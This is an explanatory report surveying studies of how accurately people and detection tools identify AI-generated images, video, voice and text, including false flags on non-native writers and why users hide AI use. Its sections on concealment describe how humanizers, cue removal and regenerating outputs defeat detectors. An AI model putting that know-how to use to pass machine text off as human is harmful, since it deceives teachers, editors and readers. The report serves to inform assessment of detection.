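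Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on everyday scenes from OpenAI's Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%, and individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. Before starting, participants expected on average to be right on 62% of the videos, close to their actual accuracy. However, they overestimated how they ranked against other people by almost 13 percentile points. Those who were more confident about individual videos than their accuracy justified were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. The study cannot show whether overconfidence caused the greater willingness to share.

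Both of these video tests removed the sound, so viewers could not check whether lips matched words. Viewers could score higher or lower on videos of people talking with the sound on.

| Test | Items judged | Generators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | hard images, one at a time | Midjourney | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | portraits, one at a time | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | pairs of faces | StyleGAN3 | 42% |
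| Barrington and colleagues | voice clips, about five seconds on average | ElevenLabs clones | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues | single sentences | ElevenLabs clones | 52% |
| Müller and Choong | voice clips, one at a time | 138 systems, old and new | 69% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | silent clips of 8–12 seconds | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | silent everyday videos | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62.5% |

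### Why familiar signs stop working

Most advice on spotting AI media lists faults such as extra fingers, odd teeth, garbled lettering, shadows that fall the wrong way, lips out of sync with speech, or a voice with no breaths. These signs were useful when generators often made such mistakes. In July 2026 an expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) asked 33 art pupils to sort artworks by origin. The pupils looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth surfaces, and recognised half of the AI works.

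This is partly because of how developers build generators. StyleGAN3, for example, learned to produce faces while a second network learned to distinguish them from real photographs. Whenever the second network learned to use a giveaway, StyleGAN3 learned to avoid it. Developers train other generators differently, but they also want to remove faults that users complain about.

Makers remove many of the remaining faults by choosing which output to keep. Sarfraz's designers made several clips for each condition and kept the best, and Lavan and colleagues regenerated voice clips that contained audible glitches. Anyone who wants to deceive can do the same. If a sign is simple enough to teach to viewers, the maker can usually notice it too, so it remains mainly in material that nobody checked. A glaring fault is still good evidence of AI, but viewers can conclude very little from not finding one.

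Voice cues can also be unreliable. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played scam calls to 22 people, who relied on pauses, filler words, changes of tone and signs of emotion to judge whether the voices were human or AI. The researchers had typed the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of speaker, so filler words could not help listeners tell them apart. The paper reports an accuracy of 37.5%, which conflicts with its finding that listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart, since that would put accuracy near 50%. Its findings about which cues people used are more trustworthy than its accuracy figure.

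Missing breaths are also an unreliable sign of an AI voice, because people who edit podcasts or voice-overs often remove breaths, clicks and hesitations from real recordings. Lavan and colleagues removed them from both the real and the AI clips in their study.

General impressions sometimes work better than lists of signs. Among Kim and Kim's participants on phones, those who said they had judged by skin texture and similar surface detail scored four percentage points higher than others of the same age and sex. Those who said they had judged by a painting-like look or by intuition scored about two points higher in each case, and other common cues made no reliable difference. These impressions fit the style of two generators at one time, and they too may stop working when that style changes.

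### Training and exceptional face recognition

Super-recognisers are people who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. Gray and colleagues tested whether they are also better at spotting AI faces, and whether five minutes of training helps. In the training, participants saw six AI faces with the fault in each pointed out, such as a "middle tooth" or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces with feedback and saw the examples again. Separate groups took the test with and without training.

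| Group | AI faces flagged, no training | AI faces flagged, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% |

Super-recognisers did better than other people even without training, but they could reliably tell real faces from AI ones only after it. Ordinary participants improved by a similar amount. Before training they tended to judge AI faces as more real than real ones and scored below chance, and afterwards they scored at chance.

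Because training helped both groups about equally, Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers already use something other than visible faults. What they use is unknown, and it may help only with still faces, because an earlier study they cite found that super-recognisers were no better than other people at detecting deepfake videos. The training works only on faces that have visible faults.

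Other short training for images has had some success. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people who had seen a few examples recognised 56% of AI images, up from 42%. They also recognised slightly more real images, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that teaching people the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy on AI faces. Even when accuracy nearly doubles, people can still often be wrong, as the ordinary participants in Gray's experiment show.

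Listeners gain less from training. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), listeners' AUROC rose only from 0.74 to 0.76 when they heard examples of fake speech beforehand. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their answers. Müller and Choong's players, who got feedback after every clip, were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, with no further gain after about twenty. Part of that rise may come from weaker players giving up sooner.

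### What sharing and editing take away

People rely on details to recognise AI-made media, and ordinary handling destroys them. Cropping can cut out a flawed hand or background. Compression discards fine texture to make a file smaller. Photographing a screen or recording a loudspeaker covers the original's traces with those of a real camera or microphone. People do these things to hide that a file is AI-made, but social networks and messaging apps also routinely shrink and recompress files, and may drop attached records such as Content Credentials.

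Screen size may affect how well people recognise AI-made content. Kim and Kim's participants on computers scored 3.65 points higher than those on phones. Accuracy also fell faster with age on phones, by about 0.6 points per year of age against 0.2 on computers. Participants chose their own device, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers could not tell ChatGPT's pictures from real photographs, even though the researchers barred phones and showed the faces at a reasonable size. The researchers suspect that viewing conditions matter a good deal.

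According to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, people are worse at spotting deepfakes when the face is upside-down, misaligned or partly hidden. This suggests that viewers judge the face as a whole, so a tight crop or an object in front of the face could reduce their accuracy more than the size of the hidden area alone would indicate.

Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately. Their clips averaged about five seconds, whereas the fake Biden call lasted forty. One reason longer clips are easier to judge is that a synthetic voice may drift in accent or identity partway through. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that such drift is much harder to hear in a short sample.

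Malinka and colleagues tested four-sentence recordings in which only one sentence was fake. In English, the two examiners flagged 65% of ElevenLabs sentences when the whole recording was synthetic but 39% (7 of 18) when only one sentence was. In Czech the rate was 63% either way, so it is uncertain whether a single fake sentence is harder to detect. The casework method is more likely to miss one, because its likelihood ratio covers the whole recording and three genuine sentences can outweigh a fake one. With this method, the examiner missed three of the four Czech recordings that contained one ElevenLabs sentence.

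### Detectors outside the laboratory

Media detectors can be excellent on material like their training data but fail on other material. Mai and colleagues found that speech detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data but only 0.25 on unfamiliar data, far below chance, because the detectors often mistook real clips for fakes. Individual listeners scored 0.74 on the same task, and averaging many listeners' answers raised the score to about 0.95.

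A detector learns whatever separates the real and AI-generated examples in its training set. That may be a trace of the generator, but it may also be the microphone or file format. When those change, the difference it learned can disappear or even reverse.

The detector in Müller and Choong's 2026 game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. It was less accurate on speech from generators that, like language models, predict their output piece by piece (about 84%) and on speech from diffusion models (about 85%). The conditions suited the detector, because most of the fakes came from published research collections and it had trained on a mix of public and internal data.

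Files found online are harder to classify because they come from new generators and have been damaged by sharing. *Bridging the Gap* tested dedicated detectors and general AI models on images that had been shared online or re-digitised, meaning turned back into files from a screen or print. Both kinds of detector lost accuracy. Malinka and colleagues note that the newest commercial voice services may be missing from detectors' training data. They recommend that forensic experts use a detector's score only after testing that detector under conditions like those of the case, and otherwise call the recording's origin inconclusive.

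### Real recordings dismissed as fake

People now often mistake genuine material for fakes. In Müller and Choong's game, players wrongly flagged 36% of real voice clips, up from 27% in a similar game in 2021, while the detection rate for fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have grown more suspicious of all recordings. That is plausible, but some of the real clips in the newer game came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and may have been easier to mistake for fakes.

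Lavan's experiments give cleaner evidence, because the real recordings stayed the same while the AI voices around them changed. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the other clips were generic AI voices, 72% when they were a mix of generic voices and clones, and 62% when they were all clones. A different group of 50 listeners heard each set, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

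The two examiners in Malinka's Czech listening test erred in opposite directions. One accepted all 16 genuine sentences but flagged only 4 of the 16 from fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings. The other flagged all 16 ElevenLabs sentences, but also 11 of the 16 genuine ones. Their combined results look moderately accurate, but a defendant with a genuine recording would fare very differently depending on who examined it. Neither examiner was highly certain of a wrong answer, so a court would have had some warning.

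Sarfraz's participants were especially doubtful of natural scenery, judging real environmental footage to be real only 48% of the time. Sarfraz and colleagues see a general bias towards assuming video is AI-made, but their participants mistook 36% of real clips for AI and 43% of AI clips for real, which suggests a slight bias the other way. Xue's participants showed almost no bias in either direction. People seem to be suspicious of real video of certain subjects rather than of video in general.

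Looking closely at a photograph cannot always settle whether it is real. In the *Characterizing Photorealism* experiment, no real photograph was recognised as real by more than 92% of viewers, and only 28% recognised the most doubted one. Some AI images were identified by almost all viewers because they contained an obvious fault, but a real photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real. People can exploit this to disown a genuine picture, an advantage often called the liar's dividend. The best evidence usually comes from outside the picture, such as the original camera file, other recordings of the same event or a witness who was there.

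## How text detectors work and how accurate they are on unaltered text

On ordinary English prose, the best detection programs now outperform most readers, flagging about 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagging fewer than one human text in a thousand. Other programs, including a free one that anyone can download, wrongly flag most human writing as AI-generated. The differences come largely from how each program works and which kinds of text its developers prepared it for.

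### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models favour likely tokens, so a statistical detector runs the finished text through its own language model and records the probability that model gave each token. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number, which is 1 divided by their geometric mean (for four tokens, the fourth root of their product).

Suppose two texts both begin "The ship sailed into the" and then continue differently. The sums below use invented probabilities and treat whole words as tokens.

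| Continuation | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour at first light | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.064 | about 2 |
| fog with horns blaring | 0.05, 0.2, 0.02, 0.5 | 0.0001 | 10 |

A perplexity of 2 means that each word was on average as hard to predict as a coin toss, while 10 is like guessing among ten equally likely words. A detector with its threshold at 5 would flag the harbour sentence as AI-generated and pass the fog sentence. Researchers often quote the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called log-perplexity or entropy, which is about 0.7 for the harbour sentence and 2.3 for the fog sentence.

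Human writing also tends to vary more from sentence to sentence than AI writing. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) says the detector GPTZero originally combined perplexity with "burstiness", the standard deviation of the perplexities of a text's sentences. Three sentences with perplexities of 10, 11 and 12 have a burstiness of about 0.8, while three with perplexities of 5, 13 and 30 have a burstiness of about 10. Low values on both measures suggested AI writing.

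Perplexity alone is a poor guide to whether a text is AI-generated, because it depends on the subject as well as the author. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes those words predictable, but a detector receives only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a very unlikely pair. The answer's perplexity was well above the average for both human and AI text.

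The detector DetectGPT compares a text with altered versions of itself. A second model replaces short stretches of the text, typically in many different ways, and DetectGPT calculates how probable the original and each variant are. Most changes tend to make a model's own output less probable, but their effect on human text is less consistent. *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that DetectGPT raised the best AUROC among detectors that need no training examples from 0.81 to 0.95.

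Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related language models to calculate two figures, then divides the first by the second. The first figure is the text's log-perplexity, measured by one model. For the second, the other model predicts the next token at every position, and the model that measured the text measures how improbable those predictions are. This estimates how hard a machine's own writing would be to predict in the same context. An unusual subject raises both figures, so dividing them largely cancels its effect. Human texts score around 1, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, such as the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

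The detector can still mistake human writing for AI text when a model has memorised it. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the AI range, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the AI side of the threshold.

Hans and colleagues reported that the detector Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It did worse when Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, tested it on three English collections of unedited text, even though they allowed a false positive rate of 5%. It caught 86% of the AI texts in one collection, 24% in another and 9% in the third. On the second collection, which Shan and colleagues had assembled from eight language models, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

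The likely reason is that newer models don't write what an older model would predict. Tang and colleagues used Falcon-7B, the small 2023 model behind Binoculars, to rank texts by predictability alone. Texts from gpt-oss-20B almost always ranked as less predictable than human writing (an AUROC of 0.03), though texts from the larger gpt-oss-120B ranked as more predictable.

Tang and colleagues' own detector measures how much a word's probability rises when the model can use all the earlier text instead of only the previous word. It then compares that rise with the rise the model's predictions imply. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 79.6% of AI texts on average, but only 37% of those from gpt-oss-20B. That false positive rate would be hard to defend in a classroom, since it means wrongly flagging one honest student in 20.

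### Learning from labelled examples

Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers give a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and software adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. The developers don't specify which features of the text it should use.

The quality of the examples therefore matters a great deal. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, chooses them. It starts with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For some of these, it has language models write a "mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the network doesn't learn to treat topic or length as a sign of AI. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives examples. For a restaurant review, the prompt asks for a review of the same business with the same star rating. For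 an essay, the model first suggests a title for the human version, then writes an essay with that title.

Adding more examples at random soon stops helping, because the network already classifies most of them correctly. So Pangram runs the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human documents, collects the ones it wrongly flags, adds them and their mirrors to the training set, and trains again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, is meant to reduce false positives.

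A classifier can still learn patterns that don't reliably separate human from AI writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained one on Czech news, magazines and books, paired with imitations by GPT-4o. It was right about 99% of the time on similar texts, but it flagged 66% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as AI-generated. It recognised 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren as human, but those files contained an unusual kind of space character. When the researchers replaced it with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42.4%.

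Detectors make fewer errors on kinds of text they were trained on. When Emi and Spero trained Pangram without any emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron as AI-generated. After they trained it on most of the Enron emails, it made no errors on 1,000 they had held back.

### From the 2023 tests to the latest ones

Early independent tests were discouraging. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools for *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023) and judged them neither accurate nor reliable. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that GPTZero correctly identified 98.1% of human-written abstracts but only 24.3% of those from ChatGPT. The tools have changed a great deal since these tests.

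Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one built on the language model RoBERTa and trained on text from GPT-2. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They then had four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each passage. The table gives the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as flagging a passage as AI-written.

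| Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate (lowest and highest among the four AI models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 97.3–98.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 97.1–99.8% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 62.7–97.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 98.2–99.5% |

RoBERTa's detection rate is uninformative because it flagged almost everything. OriginalityAI's low rate is partly due to its threshold. With a threshold fitted to each genre, it missed at most 4.5% of any model's passages. That result is a best case, because Jabarian and Imas chose and tested the fitted thresholds on the same texts.

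Half of the audit's human passages came from novels published before 2000, which people are unlikely to confuse with a chatbot's prose, and the corpus contains no student essays or academic papers. The audit also took texts from Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg's old books, three sources that Emi and Spero had already used in Pangram's own benchmark.

A larger test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), covers some of the missing genres. Its 36,427 documents included student essays, peer reviews and academic writing. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts, though the true rate of wrongly flagging such texts could still be about three in 10,000. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs.

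Desai and colleagues also found that general AI models have caught up with specialised detectors. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, without training examples or web access. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about who wrote the wording 55% of the time. On the full set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97% and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. An editor could therefore get a competent verdict, with reasons and quotations, from an ordinary chatbot.

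Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave poor reasons for its verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, it argued that a date in the text showed it was written before AI writing existed. When it used the same argument on human drafts that an AI had rewritten, it was right about who wrote the wording only 35.4% of the time, against 80.3% for such texts overall. However, the model seems to use dates more to justify its verdicts than to reach them. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they simply asked again.

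False flags may also be more common on new text. In a set of 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, the AI models flagged as AI-written 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human. Some of these could be AI articles that Pangram missed, but nobody can check who or what wrote them.

### Choosing a tolerable false positive rate

A score of 0.5 from one detector may mean something quite different from a 0.5 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest starting from a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that a user will accept. The user runs the detector on texts known to be human-written, raises the threshold until the share wrongly flagged falls to the cap, and then measures how much AI text the tool still catches. A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays under a cap of 0.5% accepts about 50 false flags.

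When at most 1% of human passages could be wrongly flagged, all three commercial tools remained usable. Pangram caught at least 99.7% of each AI model's passages, GPTZero at least 97.1% and OriginalityAI at least 86.3%. At a 0.5% limit, Pangram's results barely changed and OriginalityAI's worst result fell to 77.0%, but GPTZero caught nothing. It had apparently given about 14 human passages its highest possible score, so any threshold that avoided flagging them would also miss every AI passage.

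The paper also tries a 0.01% cap on false positives, but its corpus is too small to test this, since one false flag among 1,992 texts is already 0.05%. Guaranteeing a rate that low requires tens of thousands of human-written texts, preferably of the same kind as the texts to be checked.

A detector's accuracy on unaltered text is also a poor guide to its accuracy on altered text. Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Across all genres and AI models, Pangram missed at most 5% of the humanized passages and OriginalityAI at most 21%, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

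### Errors that fall on non-native writers

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. According to Hans and colleagues, the false positive rates of the commercial detectors in that study ranged from 48% to 76% on the TOEFL essays.

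Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to low perplexity, because a writer with a small vocabulary makes predictable word choices. The essays that all seven detectors flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, also reports that false flags dropped sharply when ChatGPT enriched the wording of the TOEFL essays and rose when it simplified the American essays. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between the two groups, who differed in age and task as well as language.

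A small vocabulary lowers a text's perplexity, but mistakes raise it, because language models assign low probabilities to misspelt or wrongly inflected words. Al Ali and colleagues later found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech, a language with many word endings, were less predictable than those by native speakers. None of the kinds of detector they tested was consistently biased against the non-native writers.

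Correcting a non-native writer's English can make some detectors more likely to flag it as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* found that professional editing of manuscripts from before ChatGPT raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. On the unedited manuscripts, the 13 detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of word ranks. The study used the same threshold for every detector, so the highest rates reflect a badly placed threshold as much as a bad detector.

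Several teams have tested newer tools on the same question, some of them on the same 91 essays.

| Detector | Essays by non-native writers of English | False positive rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, 2023 | 91 TOEFL essays | 61.3% on average | Liang and colleagues |
| GPTZero, updated in late 2023 | the same 91 | 7.7%, or 1.1% if "possible AI" doesn't count | a competitor (Emi and Spero) |
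| Plagramme, a commercial tool | the same 91 | 23.1% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Pangram, 2024 | the same 91 | 0% | its makers |
| Pangram, 2024 | 5,600 by students at Asian universities | 0.09% | its makers |
| Binoculars, 2024 | essays from an online forum for learners | about 0.3% | its makers |

The gap has narrowed a great deal, but it hasn't closed for every detector. Plagramme flagged almost a quarter of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Perplexity doesn't explain the difference, since Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were. Developers reported the lowest figures for their own detectors. Pangram's makers say they kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of its training, but the essays have been a well-known test since 2023, so passing it is weaker evidence than it once was. A school with many non-native writers would do better to test a tool on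 its own students' old essays.

Length may matter here too. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism. By the company's own account, there was a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. The paper could cite only anecdotes as evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI. *BAID* (2025) sets out to test detectors for bias by dialect, age, school grade, political leaning and other characteristics, which researchers had hardly examined before.

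### Texts that remain hard

Short texts are the most obvious difficulty. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately, and OriginalityAI returned no score for some of them. Depending on genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 3.3% of the human passages and Pangram up to 2.5%. GPTZero missed between 1.5% and 13% of very short Amazon reviews, depending on which AI wrote them. It also missed 44% of short news items by Claude Opus 4, but judging by the figures, there were only nine of them. Even with the best tool, a score for one paragraph is therefore weaker evidence than a score for the whole essay.

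Texts that mix human and AI writing are also hard to classify. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors did badly at identifying AI sentences when the segments were short or the person and the AI took turns often. The leading AI models in Desai's test recognised the wording as AI-made in 77–81% of texts that an AI had rewritten from a human draft, compared with at least 95% of fully AI-generated texts. Some of this gap is a matter of definition, because one of the test collections counts a human text as AI-written after changes to about 2% of its words.

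Formal, conventional genres are hard for statistical detectors because people write them predictably. In Al Ali's Czech data, human-written news and books had an average entropy of 3.30, while AI imitations averaged 2.14. Human-written thesis abstracts averaged 2.34, so a threshold that works well for newspapers would wrongly flag many of them. The commercial detector Plagramme did much better, flagging 4% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged 11% of those from 2023–2025, some of which may be AI-generated.

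Results in English also don't carry over reliably to other languages or to AI models that a detector's developers left out. Binoculars rarely flagged human texts in languages that are scarce in its models' training data, but it missed much of the AI text. Plagramme missed 1% of Czech texts by GPT-4o mini and 35% of those by Llama 3.1. Emi and Spero report that Pangram was at least 98% accurate in seven languages other than English in their own tests. Desai and colleagues left non-English human texts out of their false positive count because they suspected that some involved machine translation, so their near-zero rates apply only to English.

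## How concealment affects human readers

Concealing AI use can make little difference to most readers, because they barely beat guessing even on unaltered text. It can reduce the accuracy of skilled readers more. In the most thorough test so far, one of five skilled readers recognised none of the AI articles after the researchers had a model avoid its usual signs, but the majority vote of the five was right about every article in that batch.

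### What counts as concealment

Concealment means deliberately removing or masking the signs of AI use. It differs from ordinary editing in its purpose. For example, a writer who cuts "delve" from a chatbot's draft is editing if the word sounds pompous, but concealing if the aim is to keep a teacher from suspecting a chatbot. The finished text may be the same either way, so a reader cannot tell the writer's purpose from the text alone.

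Whether someone hides AI use is separate from whether the rules allow it. A student who is allowed to proofread with AI might reword the result for fear of a detector, which conceals a permitted use. Another might hand in a forbidden chatbot essay without changing the text to hide the signs.

Staying silent about AI use differs from hiding it, because a silent author leaves the signs where they are. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) separates writers who choose not to mention AI from those who intentionally hide it. Silence is very common in research. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared AI writing tools, about one in 40 of those they suspected of using AI. They could suspect the rest only because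 signs of AI remained. The ratio depends on how well the researchers recognised AI text, and disclosure may be more common in some fields. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found disclosures in 3.7% of a sample of engineering articles from 2025.

Some writers who used no AI rewrite honest prose for fear of a false accusation. Their case is harder because they may make exactly the changes that a concealer makes, such as taking out dashes and grand adjectives. But they have no AI use to hide, so their rewriting is not concealment. It is common for human writing to resemble AI writing. In a passage of their guide quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer editors warn that human text can show the same signs, since language models learned from human writing.

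Fear of being falsely accused of using AI can lead an honest writer to use it, by running their work through a humanizer, a tool sold to make AI text pass as human. An AI system has then reworded the text, so it is at least AI-assisted, and the writer now has something to hide.

### How people conceal AI text

Users have four main ways to hide the signs of AI text. They can ask the model for a different style, edit its output by hand, run the output through a rewriting tool (a paraphraser or a humanizer), or use a model fine-tuned on one author's writing. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of texts, which makes the words typical of those texts more probable.

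Asking a model to write in another style is the easiest way to hide the signs of AI, but it often leaves traces. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, had GPT-4o mini revise research abstracts while avoiding four words known as signs of AI. The words became rarer but did not disappear. Asking a model to write like a particular ordinary person doesn't work well either. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), the detector GPTZero classified fewer than 55% of such imitations as human in every test, and often fewer than 20%.

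Rewriting tools can change the facts and quotations in a text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared source texts with the versions that 11 commercial humanizers produced in October 2026. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, date, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wordings rather than reported speech. Ten of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least 20% of the documents. An open humanizer kept at least 97% of numbers and names in US government texts but reworded 67–78% of the quotations, most of which were attributed to a speaker or source.

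Those figures are approximate because they come from a rule-based checker that the researchers validated with AI annotators, not human ones. They still give editors a reason to check quotations against their sources. A mismatch is a fault in the work whoever caused it, but people misquote too, so it doesn't prove that anyone used a humanizer.

### Why people hide AI use

Readers think less of people who admit to using AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 US adults an email from an imagined sender, such as a thank-you from a friend or a nanny's job application. They told one group that the sender had written it, another that AI had generated it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about its origin, as with most real emails. Participants then rated the sender on traits such as sincerity and trustworthiness.

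Participants who knew that AI had produced the email rated the sender much lower. Those who were told nothing about who wrote it rated the sender as highly as those who knew that a person had. Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and other kinds of message, including an apology by text and a dating profile, and got the same result. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the lower ratings came from a belief that AI users had put in less effort and that their messages reflected their feelings less accurately.

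Zhu and Molnar compare these ratings with those of a careful reader, who would weigh the ratings for known human and known AI-generated messages by how likely each kind is. If a sender earns 6 points for a message known to be human and 4 for one known to be AI-generated, a reader who thinks the two equally likely should give 5. Participants rated senders as if AI use were hardly possible, although 46% of those in the original experiment had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. In an article carried by the University of Michigan, Molnar adds that people who often used AI were no more suspicious than the rest.

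These results better explain why people don't mention using AI than why they hide the signs of it. The sender of an ordinary email has no need to disguise it if nobody suspects AI, but concealment becomes worthwhile when readers are looking for AI, as many teachers, editors and employers now are. The experiments also used imagined senders and messages written entirely by AI, so the penalty for using AI to make a few corrections in real life could be smaller.

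Disclosing AI use can lower trust even when AI only helped with the work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in everyone they asked about. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) likewise found that readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had merely helped, and that several attempts to reduce the penalty failed.

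Trust fell furthest in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when someone else exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector. Admitting to AI use therefore brings a certain loss of trust, while saying nothing risks a larger one. Hiding the signs is appealing because it lowers that risk. Many people seem to reason this way at work. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of employees hid their use of AI tools, often because they feared that others would doubt their competence. That figure probably includes people who simply didn't mention their AI use, without actively concealing it.

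People who haven't used AI also fear detectors. Molnar told Dolan that some instructors see AI in writing that may be entirely human, and pointed to a growing number of lawsuits over students whom colleges had failed or expelled on suspicion of using AI. The fear has some basis, since older detectors often wrongly flagged non-native writers.

### Why removing cues works

A word or sentence pattern is a sign of AI writing only because models use it more often than people do and users leave it in. Anyone who knows the sign can remove it. A published list of signs therefore helps both readers and users who want to hide their use of AI. It may help those users more, because they can give the list to a model, while readers have to learn it.

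Volunteers compiled a guide to the signs of AI writing so they could find it on Wikipedia, according to Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026). In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a plugin that tells Anthropic's Claude to avoid 24 of the guide's patterns. beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* quotes Chen as saying "you can just tell your LLM to… not do that".

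Words known as signs of AI have also become less common in published research. Geng and Trotta counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, then began to decline in April 2024, just after other researchers had named them as signs of AI. "Significant" and "additionally", which are too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept becoming more frequent. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 14,262 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

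| Word | Uses per 10,000 words, 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Of 17 words and phrases that earlier research had linked to AI, 11 became more than twice as frequent in CHI papers between 2021–2022 and 2024. By 2026, only six were still at double their 2021–2022 level. Even at its peak, "delve" was a weak sign of AI use in any one paper, because it appeared less than once per paper on average, even though a typical CHI paper had nearly 11,000 words.

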